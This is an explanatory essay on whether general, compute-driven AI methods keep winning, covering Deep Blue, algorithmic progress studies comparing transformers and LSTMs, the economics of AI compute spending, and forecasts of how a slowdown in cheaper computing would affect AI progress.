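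By the time the team designed Deep Blue's chip, it treated raw speed as secondary. The engineers tried to fit onto one chip every rule for judging a position that they could find in chess books, plus rules to correct the known weaknesses of computer players. They also made it possible to add circuits if new weaknesses appeared. The chip took more than three years to design and had over a million transistors. The team's earlier chip, which only generated moves, had about 36,000.

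Deep Blue combined a general method, search, with an engineered evaluation, and the match result can't show how much each contributed. It is also an awkward example of cheap computing, since much of its speed came from years of skilled work on hardware that was useful for only one game. Thompson and colleagues measure compute in chess by positions searched per second, so speed gained by designing chess circuits appears in their data as computing power. So does speed gained by programmers who found quicker ways to evaluate a position on an ordinary machine.

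If Stockfish 8 could have matched Kasparov on a 1997 desktop, as Hippke's experiment suggests, then beating him did not require a supercomputer. Either cheap computing or better search and evaluation could have reached that level, but in 1997 no one had yet written the better software, while the computing was available.

### Why the shares do not settle the cause

Software and hardware also affect each other's value, so any division of credit between them is partly arbitrary. The ratings in this table are invented to show the problem.

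| | Old machine | New machine |
|---|---|---|
| Old program | 2,400 | 2,600 |
| New program | 2,500 | 3,000 |

The new program on the new machine scores 600 points higher than the old program on the old machine. The new machine adds 200 points to the old program, a third of the total, but 500 points to the new program, or 83 percent. Both are correct calculations of the machine's share. They differ because the new machine alone adds 200 points and the new program alone adds 100, while the other 300 require both.

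Real chess programs behave somewhat like this. Stockfish's advantage over the programs of the time shrank on the slowest machines Hippke considered, from the 386 era around 1989. Neural-network programs lost more strength than Stockfish on slow processors, and some networks would not run on old machines at all. Monte Carlo tree search, the 2006 algorithm that let Go programs improve quickly, judges moves by sampling many possible continuations, so its value depends on how many the machine can sample.

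A slow computer can also prevent people from discovering software that would have run on it. According to a comment below Hippke's second post, Stockfish's developers test each change by playing thousands of very short games. A good desktop processor from 2021 runs Stockfish about 11,500 times faster than a 75 MHz Pentium from 1995, so a day of testing on the newer processor would have taken the Pentium about 31 years. Stockfish 8 could have played at Kasparov's level on a 1997 PC, but its developers could hardly have found all its improvements using one. Comparing programs on equal hardware credits those improvements entirely to software, even though cheap computing helped produce them.

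So Sutton's causal claim could be right even if compute's measured share in recent chess is only a third. It would be wrong if programmers could have found most of the improvements on slow machines, which the experiments don't test. More recent comparisons have a similar problem. In the h1 theorem-proving test, only the language model changed, but a newer model usually differs from the old one in training compute, data and algorithms all at once.

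## Do better algorithms pay off only with more computing power?

In the invented chess ratings, a faster machine added 200 points to the old program and 500 to the new one. Something similar happens with language models, and researchers can measure it by training an old algorithm and a new one with several amounts of compute. "Algorithm" here means everything about training except the amount of compute, including the network's design and how a developer splits the compute between a larger model and more data. Researchers report the compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times as much compute the old algorithm would need to match the new one. If the old algorithm needs 6 × 10^18 FLOP to reach a certain quality and the new one needs 2 × 10^18, the gain is 3.

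An algorithmic improvement that is worth 3 times as much compute at one budget may not be worth 3 times as much at another. In the scaling law L = aC^(−b), where L is the error and C is the compute, an improvement that lowers a but leaves b alone is worth the same multiple of compute at every scale. An improvement that raises b makes the error fall faster as compute grows, so its gain keeps rising. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) assumes a constant gain in its main estimate of algorithmic progress, but acknowledges in an appendix that the gain could grow substantially with the budget. If it does, part of the progress that researchers have credited to better software would not have happened without more compute.

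### Transformers against LSTMs

Ho and colleagues (2024) surveyed published language models and estimated that training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found much smaller gains when they removed improvements one at a time from a small transformer with 3.6 million parameters. A newer activation function (the calculation that each unit applies to its input) improved efficiency by a factor of 1.17, and a newer way of encoding word order improved it by a factor of 1.44. Newer schedules for adjusting the learning rate improved it by a factor of less than 1.05.

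The improvements also overlapped. If the separate gains of four of them had multiplied, a transformer without any of the four would have needed about 3.4 times as much compute, but it needed only 1.33 times as much. Combining the gains claimed in separate papers this way will therefore overestimate the total.

The researchers then compared transformers with LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), a leading design for language before 2017. An LSTM reads a text one token at a time and keeps a running memory of it, while a transformer processes all the tokens at once. The researchers trained transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of similar sizes on the same collection of web pages, tuning the learning rate separately for each design. They scored each model by its loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token. Text is partly unpredictable, so no model can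 remove all of the loss. They set the unavoidable part at 1.9 and fitted the scaling law to the rest.

The exponent b was 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. On the fitted curves, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss of 5.3 and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. Both are easy targets, since a model with a loss of 4.4 is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 80 equally likely tokens. At the compute levels of 2017, when the transformer appeared, the curves imply that the LSTM needed about 77 times as much compute to reach the same loss.

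A small difference in b has a large effect over time. Halving the avoidable part of the loss takes about 31,000 times as much compute with an LSTM and about 1,700 times as much with a transformer. If price-performance grows 49 percent a year, a developer with a fixed budget would wait 26 years to afford that increase with the LSTM and 19 years with the transformer.

Other improvements gave a constant gain. Adam, a rule for adjusting a network's parameters during training, needed a little over half as much compute as the older stochastic gradient descent, and this ratio hardly changed with scale. The comparison is somewhat unreliable because training with stochastic gradient descent was unstable and worked only with carefully chosen settings. The four improvements that overlapped also had little effect on the slope. A transformer built to the original 2017 recipe had an exponent of 0.089,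 close to the modern version's 0.093.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) offers a rough check on the figure of 77. It compares the compute the original transformer used for translation with that of the best earlier systems, and estimates a 20- to 50-fold gain. The earlier systems were not all LSTMs, and translation is a different task, so the two estimates agree only on the order of magnitude.

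### Two changes and a long extrapolation

Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the scale of large training runs in 2023. They estimate that training became about 3,360 times more efficient from 2012 to 2023. The switch from LSTMs to transformers accounts for a factor of 352, a new way of dividing compute between model size and data for 3.7, and the constant gains combined for 2.6. Measured logarithmically, the two changes that depend on scale make up 88 percent of the progress. The earlier survey's estimate of 22,000 is 6.5 times higher. The difference could come from better data, improvements that nobody tested, or errors in either estimate.

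In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised developers to spend most of any additional compute on a larger model. With ten times the compute, their recipe makes the model 5.4 times larger and uses 1.9 times as much data. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that developers should divide the increase more evenly. Their recipe, named after a model called Chinchilla, makes the model 2.8 times larger and uses 3.5 times as much data for the same increase in compute. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from switching recipes with the DeepMind formula, which they took as correct, and did not test it by training models. By their calculation, the two recipes are almost equally good at 10^20 FLOP, and the newer one is 3.7 times more efficient at 1.3 × 10^22 and about 9 times at 2 × 10^23. A laboratory that could afford only the smallest of these runs would therefore have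 gained little by switching.

The figure of 3,360 is extrapolated far beyond the experiments, which used roughly 10^17 FLOP at most, about 100,000 times less than the 2023 scale. If the difference between the two exponents is 25 percent smaller or larger than measured, while the curves still match the measurements at 10^16 FLOP, the total falls to 485 or rises to 35,860. Another version of the paper gives 6,930. Researchers have also spent years learning to train large transformers, and the paper acknowledges that nobody has made a comparable effort with LSTMs, which might scale better with more tuning. The conclusion that the two scale-dependent changes account for most of the progress is much more secure than the total, because it holds under all the exponents the paper tested.

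Their share may even be too low, because the researchers assumed that mixture-of-experts models give the same twofold gain at every scale. These models divide parts of a network into many sections, called experts, and use only a few for each token. In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained more than 300 models at the Chinese company Ant Group and found that the gain over an ordinary transformer rises with the compute budget. They predicted a more than sevenfold gain at 10^22 FLOP. They then trained a mixture-of-experts model that used 0.85 billion parameters per token and an ordinary one with 6.1 billion, both on a trillion tokens. The mixture-of-experts model did slightly better with less computation. This is only one pair of models, but unlike the LSTM comparison, it tests the prediction at a realistic size.

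Progress that depends on scale is also hard to express as a yearly rate. Suppose a laboratory trains a larger mixture-of-experts transformer every year and changes nothing else. Its algorithm appears to improve by about 63 percent a year compared with an LSTM trained on the same budget, but not at all compared with an ordinary transformer if the gain from experts is counted as a constant factor of 2. Both calculations are correct, but they use different baselines.

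Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026) uses figures from the first version of the MIT study to estimate what would have happened without the growth in compute. From 2017 to 2025, algorithms became 21,400 times more efficient for developers who kept up with the largest training runs, but only 155 times more efficient for developers who stayed at 10^18 FLOP. Efficiency doubled about every 7 months in the first case and every 13 months in the second. Most of the 155-fold gain came from the transformer, so developers who stayed at that scale gained very little afterward.

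### Gains that shrink as models grow

Sanderson and colleagues tried to separate compute-dependent advances, which help mainly at high compute, from compute-independent ones, which help at every scale. Some improvements fit neither type because they help less at a larger scale. The researchers trained versions of a small open-source language model with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, and measured how quickly each modified version reached the loss of the unmodified one.

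| Change to the model | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Layer normalization | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Normalization, rotary encoding and FlashAttention together | 3.48 | 1.80 |

Attention is the step in which a transformer weighs how much each token matters to the others. Sparse attention limits each token to some of the tokens before it, and multi-query attention shares some of the stored information to make inference more efficient. Sanderson and colleagues classed both as compute-dependent. As expected, both made the smaller model less efficient and did less harm to the larger one. But the reported gains were below 1 even for the larger model, meaning that neither method improved its efficiency, so the experiment doesn't show that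 they would help at a larger scale. These figures also conflict with the reported losses. At the larger size, both methods reached a lower loss than the unmodified model, which should mean a gain of at least 1 under the paper's definition.

The compute-independent changes helped at both sizes, but their combined gain fell by almost half when the model only doubled in size. The researchers describe this as a slightly smaller benefit. The drop could be an accident of training for a fixed 50,000 steps, less than a tenth of a full run. It could also mean that small models exaggerate the value of improvements that seem to work at every size.

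Wen, Hall and Ma (2025) found such a pattern in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, a larger study of ten optimizers, the rules for adjusting a model's parameters during training. The best newer optimizers trained a model with 100 million parameters 1.4 times as efficiently as AdamW, the standard choice. At 1.2 billion parameters, they were only 1.1 times as efficient. Developers of new optimizers had claimed that theirs were 1.4 to 2 times as efficient.

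Data filters that improve a model when compute is scarce can make it worse when compute is plentiful. Developers usually remove low-quality web pages before training, using rules that people designed. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, took a sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and made five filtered versions that kept between 2 and 50 percent of it. They trained models of different sizes on this data, with many passes over the same text. The unfiltered sample gave the worst results with little compute, but for models with at least 330 million parameters it gave the best results once there was enough compute. Large models even benefited when the researchers added pages with their words in random order.

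This closely matches Sutton's history, but the date of the crossover depends on how fast compute grows. Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on their full archive of 240 trillion tokens could beat training on a standard filtered version from about 10^30 FLOP, so filtering is the right choice below that. The largest runs today use around 10^26, according to a proposal that Forethought describes, so developers would need 10,000 times more. If training compute keeps growing 4.17-fold a year, they will have it in about six and a half years. If their budgets stop growing and only price-performance improves, at 49 percent a year, it will take 23 years.

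### Ideas that are cheap to find

Researchers often don't need much compute to invent algorithms, even if the most valuable ones need a lot to be useful. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) studied 36 innovations used in two strong open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Barnett used the original papers to estimate the total compute of each innovation's experiments and the speed of the hardware. The inventors could have developed about half of the innovations on no more than eight H100 chips. About half would also have needed no more total compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2. Nine of the 36 used a negligible amount of calculation because they were faster ways to do the same arithmetic, although testing some of these took many chips for a short time.

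The transformer is one of the algorithms that took little compute to develop. Barnett estimates that all the experiments in the 2017 paper took 4 × 10^19 FLOP, and its authors ran each one on a single machine with eight chips. By the MIT extrapolation, the transformer reduced the compute developers needed by a factor of 352 at 2023 compute levels. Its inventors needed only enough compute to see that it was better than existing systems, and most of its value appeared later, when other people trained much larger models.

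Barnett, like Sanderson and colleagues, concludes that limits on chips would not stop researchers from finding better algorithms, while Gundlach and colleagues conclude that such limits could slow algorithmic progress substantially. These conclusions are compatible, because a laboratory with eight H100s could have invented the transformer without being able to get most of its benefit. Barnett's count probably understates the compute that innovation required, because he includes only the experiments in the published papers and leaves out failed attempts and the later, larger tests that showed an idea still worked at scale. He also starts from innovations that Meta and DeepSeek had already chosen to use. A laboratory limited to small models would have had less evidence for telling its good ideas from its many others, including optimizers whose advantage disappears at a larger size. On the other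 hand, as Barnett points out, researchers who were short of compute would have designed experiments that needed less of it.

More compute also makes some good ideas easier to recognize. Forethought argues that if nobody had discovered the transformer before 2026, even a badly built one would now beat an LSTM so clearly that researchers could not miss it. The difference between the Kaplan and Chinchilla recipes, by contrast, would be easy to miss in small experiments, since the two perform almost equally at 10^20 FLOP.

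The compute used to develop new algorithms is growing too. Excluding innovations that used negligible compute, Barnett found that the compute used in the experiments behind a new innovation grew by a factor of 2.53 a year (95 percent interval 1.86 to 3.38). He estimated that price-performance grew by a factor of about 1.3 a year, which explains only 28 percent of that increase on a logarithmic scale. Most of the growth came from higher spending, as it did for the largest training runs.

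### Why efficiency can raise spending

If an algorithm halves the compute needed for a given model, a developer could spend half as much on chips or train a model four times as large. Economists call the second response a rebound. When it is strong enough to increase total consumption, they call it the Jevons paradox, after the nineteenth-century economist who described it for coal.

The question became urgent for chip investors after DeepSeek trained a strong model with about a tenth of the compute that comparable models used. Many commentators expected AI companities to need fewer chips. Epoch AI argued that they would buy more, for two reasons. Better algorithms improve the results of a large training run, which makes the run more worthwhile (the performance effect). They also make AI services cheaper, so customers use more of them, sometimes in place of human labor (the substitution effect).

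Total spending depends on the elasticity of substitution between AI and everything else people buy, which is a different quantity from the σ between researchers and compute. AI services take a larger share of spending as they get cheaper only if this elasticity is above 1, the same threshold as for σ.

Epoch's main evidence is that spending on AI compute rose more than a thousandfold during the deep-learning era, while algorithmic progress cut the compute needed for the same performance about threefold each year. This rules out the claim that efficiency always reduces spending. It doesn't show that efficiency caused the increase, because investors had other reasons to spend more, such as the growing abilities of larger models. Spending might have risen even faster if algorithms had improved less, because developers would have needed more chips to get the same results.

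The longer history of computing is more mixed. Between 1945 and 2006 the price of computation fell by a factor of more than a trillion. Spending on computers rose from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1 percent of US economic output in 2000, but has since fallen to about 0.6 percent, even though computers kept getting cheaper. Epoch suggests that the market became saturated, as happened with phones, since few people want two. It also warns against relying on the Jevons paradox, because most studies of modern energy use find that efficiency reduces consumption. Epoch expects AI to be different if it can do most of the work that people do, since businesses would then have reason to spend on compute what they now spend on wages. Past spending can't confirm that forecast, because it depends on what AI will be able to do.

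Scale-dependent algorithms make the performance effect stronger. On the MIT curves, ten times the compute removes 14 percent of an LSTM's avoidable loss and 19 percent of a transformer's. An improvement with a constant gain, such as Adam, leaves that percentage unchanged. The transformer therefore let developers gain more from each further increase in compute, which is a plausible reason they spent so much more after 2017.

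### Cheap computing helps twice

The two exponents together imply that increasing a transformer's compute tenfold is worth as much as increasing an LSTM's compute about 24-fold. When computing became ten times cheaper, developers who had switched to transformers could afford ten times as much calculation, and the transformer's advantage over the LSTM also grew by a factor of 2.4. Developers who had stayed with the LSTM would have gained only the factor of ten.

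A developer who already uses transformers doesn't get the additional 2.4 again, at least when comparing this year's model with last year's. Cheaper computing brings that developer a second benefit only if it makes another scale-dependent algorithm worth using. Such algorithms may be too rare to expect one with every fall in price, since the transformer and the Chinchilla recipe appeared five years apart.

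If the price of computing stopped falling and budgets stopped growing, developers would lose both benefits. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models how slower growth in compute would affect the length of the software tasks that AI agents can complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take people. That length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In the model, better algorithms come from experiments, which need compute, so if compute grows half as fast, the task length also grows half as fast and doubles every 14 months.

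The result depends on the link between experiments and algorithms. Suppose instead that algorithms improved 3.5-fold a year, the model's estimate of recent progress, regardless of compute, and that training compute had been growing 4.17-fold a year. Halving the growth of compute would then slow the combined growth by only 27 percent. The true slowdown is probably between the two estimates, since Barnett's catalog shows that people can develop many ideas with little compute, while the MIT results suggest that the most valuable ones need scale to produce gains.

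A stall in computing growth might also slow algorithmic progress less if it came after a period of rapid growth. Forethought suggests that each increase in compute makes new algorithms worth finding, and that researchers take time to find them. If chips stopped improving after developers had built enormous data centers, researchers could have years of improvements left to find at that scale. Past progress at a constant 10^18 FLOP would then be a poor guide to what they could achieve at a constant 10^27. Forethought considers reinforcement learning the likely source of the largest recent jump in performance, but no one has measured how its gains change with compute.

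## Would general methods keep winning if computing stopped getting cheaper?

General methods would stay ahead in the fields where they already lead, but they would overtake other methods in new fields much more slowly unless larger budgets or better algorithms made up for the missing hardware progress. Budgets could do this for a few years if they kept growing at recent rates. It is harder to say how long algorithms could, because many of the best ones help only with more compute.

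### What could stop prices from falling?

Computing was still getting cheaper in November 2026, when Epoch AI estimated that price-performance had grown 49 percent a year since 2023. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, found that the cost of computation had continued to fall rapidly, even allowing for new types of chips and cloud computing, but more slowly since the mid-2010s. AlphaGo, the transformer and large language models all date from this slower period. General methods can therefore advance while prices fall more slowly than before, at least when developers are willing to spend more.

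The best-known threat to cheaper computing is the limit on how small transistors can get. According to Asterisk's *Moore's law may be coming to an end*, the law has either stalled already or will soon reach physical limits, depending on the measure of chip performance. Manufacturers can still make chips larger or stack them, but this doesn't make each transistor cheaper.

A calculation can't cost less than the electricity it uses. An H100, including its share of the server and cooling, draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, which costs about 14 cents an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Renting one cost $1.70 an hour in October 2025, before the shortage. If chips never became more energy-efficient but everything except electricity became free, computing could get about twelve times cheaper, which is about six years of progress at 49 percent a year. Progress would stop sooner in practice, since chips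 and buildings will never be free.

Memory may be a tighter limit. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* (May 2026) reports that memory had grown to nearly two thirds of the component cost of AI chips. If memory stopped getting cheaper and all the other components became free, the same money would buy the components of only 1.5 times as many chips. Memory's share is unusually high because of the shortage, so the limit is probably looser than this. Epoch AI also estimates that the total memory bandwidth of AI chips has been growing 4.0- to 4.5-fold a year. If bandwidth per dollar still grows at its long-run rate of 8 percent a year, cheaper memory explains only about 5 percent of that growth on a logarithmic scale, and the rest came from higher spending.

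Falling profit margins could keep making computing cheaper for a while after hardware progress stalled. At what Google pays for them, its own chips deliver about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as the average. If competition forced every seller to match that, buyers would gain the equivalent of 2.3 years of progress, but only once.

Power supply mostly limits how much computing developers can have rather than what each calculation costs to produce. The largest US power plants have historically taken two to six years to build, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*. A power shortage could still raise the price of renting computing, as the chip shortage did in 2026.

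### How long could bigger budgets replace cheaper chips?

If the price of compute stayed flat, the amount of it would grow as fast as spending. AllianceBernstein's *Proof Pending*, a report by an investment firm, estimates that capital spending on AI will grow 76 percent in 2026, down from a peak of 85 percent in 2024, and expects growth to keep slowing through 2030. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts this spending at close to $1 trillion a year. World output is roughly $120 trillion, so AI takes about 0.8 percent of it. If output grows 5 percent a year before inflation, the time until AI spending reaches a given share is

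years = ln(limit / 0.83%) / ln((1 + spending growth) / 1.05)

AllianceBernstein also quotes a technology executive who said spending could reach $4 trillion in 2030. Even that would require growth of only 41 percent a year from 2026, so the table includes both rates.

| Share of world output | Years to reach it at 76 percent a year | Years to reach it at 41 percent a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 1.7 | 3.0 |
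| 5 percent | 3.5 | 6.1 |
| 10 percent | 4.8 | 8.4 |

Nobody knows how large a share of GDP AI spending could reach. Willison (2025) quotes the investor Paul Kedrosky, who estimated in July 2025 that spending on AI data centers, as a share of GDP, was about 20 percent of the railroads' peak. If that share grew 76 percent a year, it would rise fivefold and match the railroads in about three years, in the second half of 2028. Investors could go beyond the railroad peak if AI did much of the work that people now do, but they would have to believe in those returns before seeing them.

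If annual spending grew 76 percent a year, it would be about seven times higher when it reached 5 percent of world output. Developers would then buy seven times as much compute as they do now if prices stayed flat, and about 28 times as much if price-performance kept growing 49 percent a year. After that, spending could grow only about as fast as the economy.

Epoch AI calculated in June 2026 that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Once it does, they have to draw down savings or raise money from lenders and shareholders. Epoch nevertheless concluded in an August case study of Anthropic that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

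The top laboratories have other ways to get more compute, though each has a limit. They can take a larger share of the world's chips, most of which other companies use. For example, if a laboratory had a tenth of the world's compute and its supply grew fourfold a year while the total grew 2.5-fold, it would have about 40 percent after three years. Epoch AI points out that growth at the top laboratories would then depend more directly on total production. Laboratories can also use a larger share of their compute for training, or train for longer, though runs become uneconomic beyond about nine months.

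A stall would also keep old chips in use longer. Kedrosky stresses that AI data centers need frequent new hardware to protect their profits, but this is largely because newer chips are cheaper to use. If chips stopped improving, owners would replace them only when they broke. A company that buys the same number of chips every year and keeps them for six years instead of four ends up with 50 percent more chips in service. That equals about one year of hardware progress at 49 percent a year.

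### Longer waits

Getting compute also takes longer for larger projects. Epoch AI's 2025 essay on lead times estimates that a laboratory can rent up to $30 million of GPUs almost immediately, while buying them takes about half a year. A $3 billion data center takes one to two years. Spending $300 billion would require new chip factories, which take four or five years. Investors are unlikely to commit a trillion dollars at once because they don't know what it will earn, so they will probably increase spending in steps, perhaps tenfold each time, and wait for the results. If every tenfold increase adds a year, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2035 rather than around 2030 as the earlier trend implied.

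The size of the delay is uncertain even within the essay. It starts by giving about a year for each tenfold increase, but near the end it refers to eight months and calls four plausible. So far, events have moved faster than the essay predicted. Its trend assumed that OpenAI's compute grew 2.2-fold a year, but by 2026 Epoch put the growth in OpenAI's spending on compute at threefold. The essay expected Meta's Hyperion data center in late 2029 or 2030. According to Epoch's November figures, it should have the computing capacity of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, though that may be only part of the finished site.

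*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* estimates how much slower growth in compute spending would delay AI progress. It uses OpenAI's projection of its own compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. On that projection, AI agents that complete month-long software tasks half the time arrive in 2033, instead of 2029 as the simple trend implies. Agents that complete them 80 percent of the time arrive seven years later than the trend implies, because more of the progress they require comes after spending growth slows.

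This forecast still assumes that compute per dollar improves as fast as it did from 2018 to 2025, so the delays would be longer if compute stopped getting cheaper. It also assumes that finding better algorithms requires more experiments. If people or AI systems could find them without more experiments, the delays would be shorter. The researchers checked one part of their model by comparing different sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 and of Qwen 2.5, a Chinese model family. Within each family, the length of task a model could do rose with training compute roughly as predicted, but the gains leveled off somewhat for the largest models.

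### The crossover with slower hardware progress

In the crossover example, the general method costs 100 times as much as the engineered one today and becomes cheaper after 11.5 years. The table shows how long the crossover takes at slower rates of progress, for three initial cost gaps.

| Growth in price-performance | 2 times the cost | 10 times the cost | 100 times the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 percent a year | 1.7 years | 5.8 years | 11.5 years |
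| 20 percent a year | 3.8 years | 12.6 years | 25 years |
| 10 percent a year | 7.3 years | 24 years | 48 years |
| 5 percent a year | 14 years | 47 years | 94 years |
| None | never | never | never |

If computing per dollar grows 10 percent a year, the general method will take 48 years to become cheaper, which is probably longer than the rest of a researcher's career. Rising wages shorten the wait a little. If engineers' pay grows 3 percent a year after inflation, the wait falls to 37 years. With no hardware progress at all, that wage growth would make the general method cheaper after 156 years, whereas with flat wages it never would be.

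Larger budgets don't shorten these times, because they don't make the general method cheaper. A rich company can use the general method anyway, which makes sense when it can do something the engineered method can't or when it serves many customers. In the example, the general method would already pay for itself if it replaced 100 engineered systems. After ten years, it would need to replace only two if growth were 49 percent a year, or 39 if growth were 10 percent. If growth stopped completely, the threshold would stay at 100, so companies would build new general systems mainly for common needs such as writing and programming.

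Better algorithms could close the gap without cheaper chips. The general method's cost is the price of compute times the amount used, so halving the amount saves as much as halving the price. At the pace Ho and colleagues estimated for language models, about 2.8-fold a year, the 100-fold gap would close in 4.5 years with no hardware progress. That estimate is too optimistic for a world where compute has stopped growing. At the slower pace Forethought found for developers who stayed at 10^18 FLOP, closing the gap would take about seven years, and even that assumes another invention as valuable as the transformer.

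### Fields already won and fields still open

If computing stopped getting cheaper, general methods would keep the advantages they already had. A learned speech recognizer that was cheaper and better than a hand-built one when chips stopped improving would remain so, and its owner would already have paid for the training. Even if compute became more expensive, as it did for renters in 2026, the owner would only pay more to run the system and retrain it occasionally. A large, lasting price increase could make hand-built methods competitive again where they were close in cost to learned ones, but not in chess or speech, where the difference is enormous.

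Engineers could still catch up by improving their systems while the general method stood still. The quickest way would usually be to add knowledge to the learned system. Stockfish's developers combined the two in the opposite order, adding a learned network to their search. Chung advises adding structure now and removing it later, but developers remove structure because more compute makes it unnecessary. Without more compute, they would have little reason to remove it, so each useful addition could stay and the cycle that Sutton describes would stop.

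Engineered methods would last longest in fields where the general method still needs much more compute than anyone can justify. *The Changing Role of Symbolic Methods in Artificial Intelligence* attributes the long dominance of symbolic methods to scarce computation, and in those fields the scarcity would persist. The paper uses a traffic light to show how symbols save computation. The light reduces a complicated intersection to three colors, each with a simple rule for drivers. Self-driving cars that track every vehicle and predict its path could cross without the light. The richer the model, the less explicit reasoning a system needs, but rich models take a lot of compute.

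In a stall, symbolic methods would therefore keep the problems for which a rich model is still too expensive. The paper has no measurements showing which problems these are, so its argument supports the direction of the change but gives little indication of its size. The paper also identifies a second use for symbolic methods that doesn't depend on the price of chips. People have limited memory and attention too, so they will still want rules and specifications they can read to check what machines do.

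### Diminishing returns

A stall would matter less if extra compute no longer improved models much. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that models trained on small budgets will approach the best ones. They use the formula L = 1070·C^(−0.155) + 1.7, where L is the model's loss in predicting text, C is the effective compute and 1.7 is the lowest loss any model can approach. They compare a developer who spends $1,000 on training every year with one who starts at the same level and raises spending 3.57-fold a year. Both benefit from chips that improve 1.4-fold a year and algorithms that improve 2.8-fold.

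The big spender's advantage in loss peaks at 0.20 after about 3.3 years. By the tenth year it has shrunk to 0.09, even though the big spender is by then paying more than 300,000 times as much. Both models' losses are approaching 1.7, so there is little left to gain. Developers who only want to run a good model catch up sooner, because the price of running one has been falling at least ninefold a year.

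This result depends on cheaper computing, or at least on better algorithms. If hardware stopped improving in their model but spending and algorithms continued as before, the difference would peak later, after 4.1 years, and would be larger, at 0.24. If algorithms stopped improving too, the small developer would never make any progress, and the difference would grow until the big spender had nothing left to gain. Gundlach and colleagues tested a stall in the growth of investment after five years, rather than a stall in hardware. It had little effect because big spenders were already getting very little for their money.

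The weakest step is the assumption that small differences in loss mean small differences in ability. The researchers acknowledge that a model may need to learn the rules of arithmetic to predict a few tokens correctly, which would barely change its average loss. Competitors who look for each other's weaknesses could also turn a small advantage into frequent wins. Reinforcement learning is another problem, because a model that learns from its own attempts is no longer trained to match a fixed body of human text. The researchers' evidence from real models is mixed. Models that cost 50 cents to a dollar per million tokens had moved remarkably close to the best ones on a test of general knowledge, but the advantage of large models over small ones seemed constant or growing.

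Sara Hooker, formerly head of research at the AI company Cohere, thinks that making models larger has nearly stopped improving them. Her paper *On the Slow Death of Scaling* notes that Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters outperforms Falcon with 180 billion, and that many recent gains came from methods that need little training compute, such as training a small model on a large one's answers. Dubach's *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* cites her example of Aya 23, which beats the much older BLOOM with 4.5 percent of its parameters. Kahn's *Former Cohere exec Sara Hooker has raised $50 million* (2026) reports that Hooker told Fortune most laboratories won't quadruple the size of their models each year because of "saturation in the architecture".

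These comparisons are weaker evidence about compute than they seem, because a small model can take as much compute to train as a large one. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so a model with 8 billion parameters uses about as much as one with 176 billion if it trains on 22 times as much text. Meta trained the smallest Llama 3 on the same huge collection of text as the version with 405 billion parameters. A small model can therefore be an example of scaling if the added compute is used to train on more text instead of to train more parameters.

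Hooker made her prediction more specific in a conference talk, *Gradient-Free Continual Learning* (Hooker, 2026). She said that leading laboratories would not make their models another four times larger with the current architecture, although a new architecture could change that. She expects better returns from compute used after the initial training. Audience members objected that reinforcement learning also needs many GPUs and that small models often learn from large ones, and she agreed that the best models remain large. Hooker has a commercial interest, since her company, Adaption Labs, sells an alternative to ever-larger training runs. Even if she is right, cheaper computing would still help developers, who would use it for something other than larger models.

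The philosopher Toby Ord expects scaling to continue but to matter less. His essay *The Scaling Paradox*, published by Forethought, notes that OpenAI's charts from 2020 look like steady progress partly because both axes are logarithmic. He calculates that developers have to double compute 20 times to halve the loss. On a fixed budget, that would take 35 years if compute per dollar grew 49 percent a year, and 145 years if it grew 10 percent a year.

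In Ord's view, reinforcement learning has not given developers a cheap way to keep improving models. Ord (2025), in *How well does RL scale?*, concludes that most of its gains come from letting models think longer before they answer. According to *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, a summary of his essays, ten times as much reinforcement learning gives about the same gain as three times as much compute for each answer. In February 2026, in Tremlett and Ord's *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, Ord wrote that he expects the boost that scaling gives to AI progress to fall by about half, with "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026". He also allows that a new kind of scaling may arrive as each old one fades, as happened repeatedly with Moore's law. If none does, researchers will matter more than they have recently, as Sutton's essay also implies.

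A writer featured on the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular) expects training compute to grow three to four times more slowly after 2027 to 2029. At that rate, the next increase as large as the one in the six years after ChatGPT would take 20 to 25 years.

### The case that scaling continues

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* concluded that investment, data, hardware and energy could all keep growing at current rates until 2030. It names three things that could break the trend: a change in how investors or governments treat AI, a shortage of chips or power, and AI systems that automate research. Its conclusion is hard to reconcile with the institute's own essay on lead times, which moved the trillion-dollar cluster to 2035. The report mostly assesses whether growth is feasible, while the essay adds that investors will want to see returns before each step.

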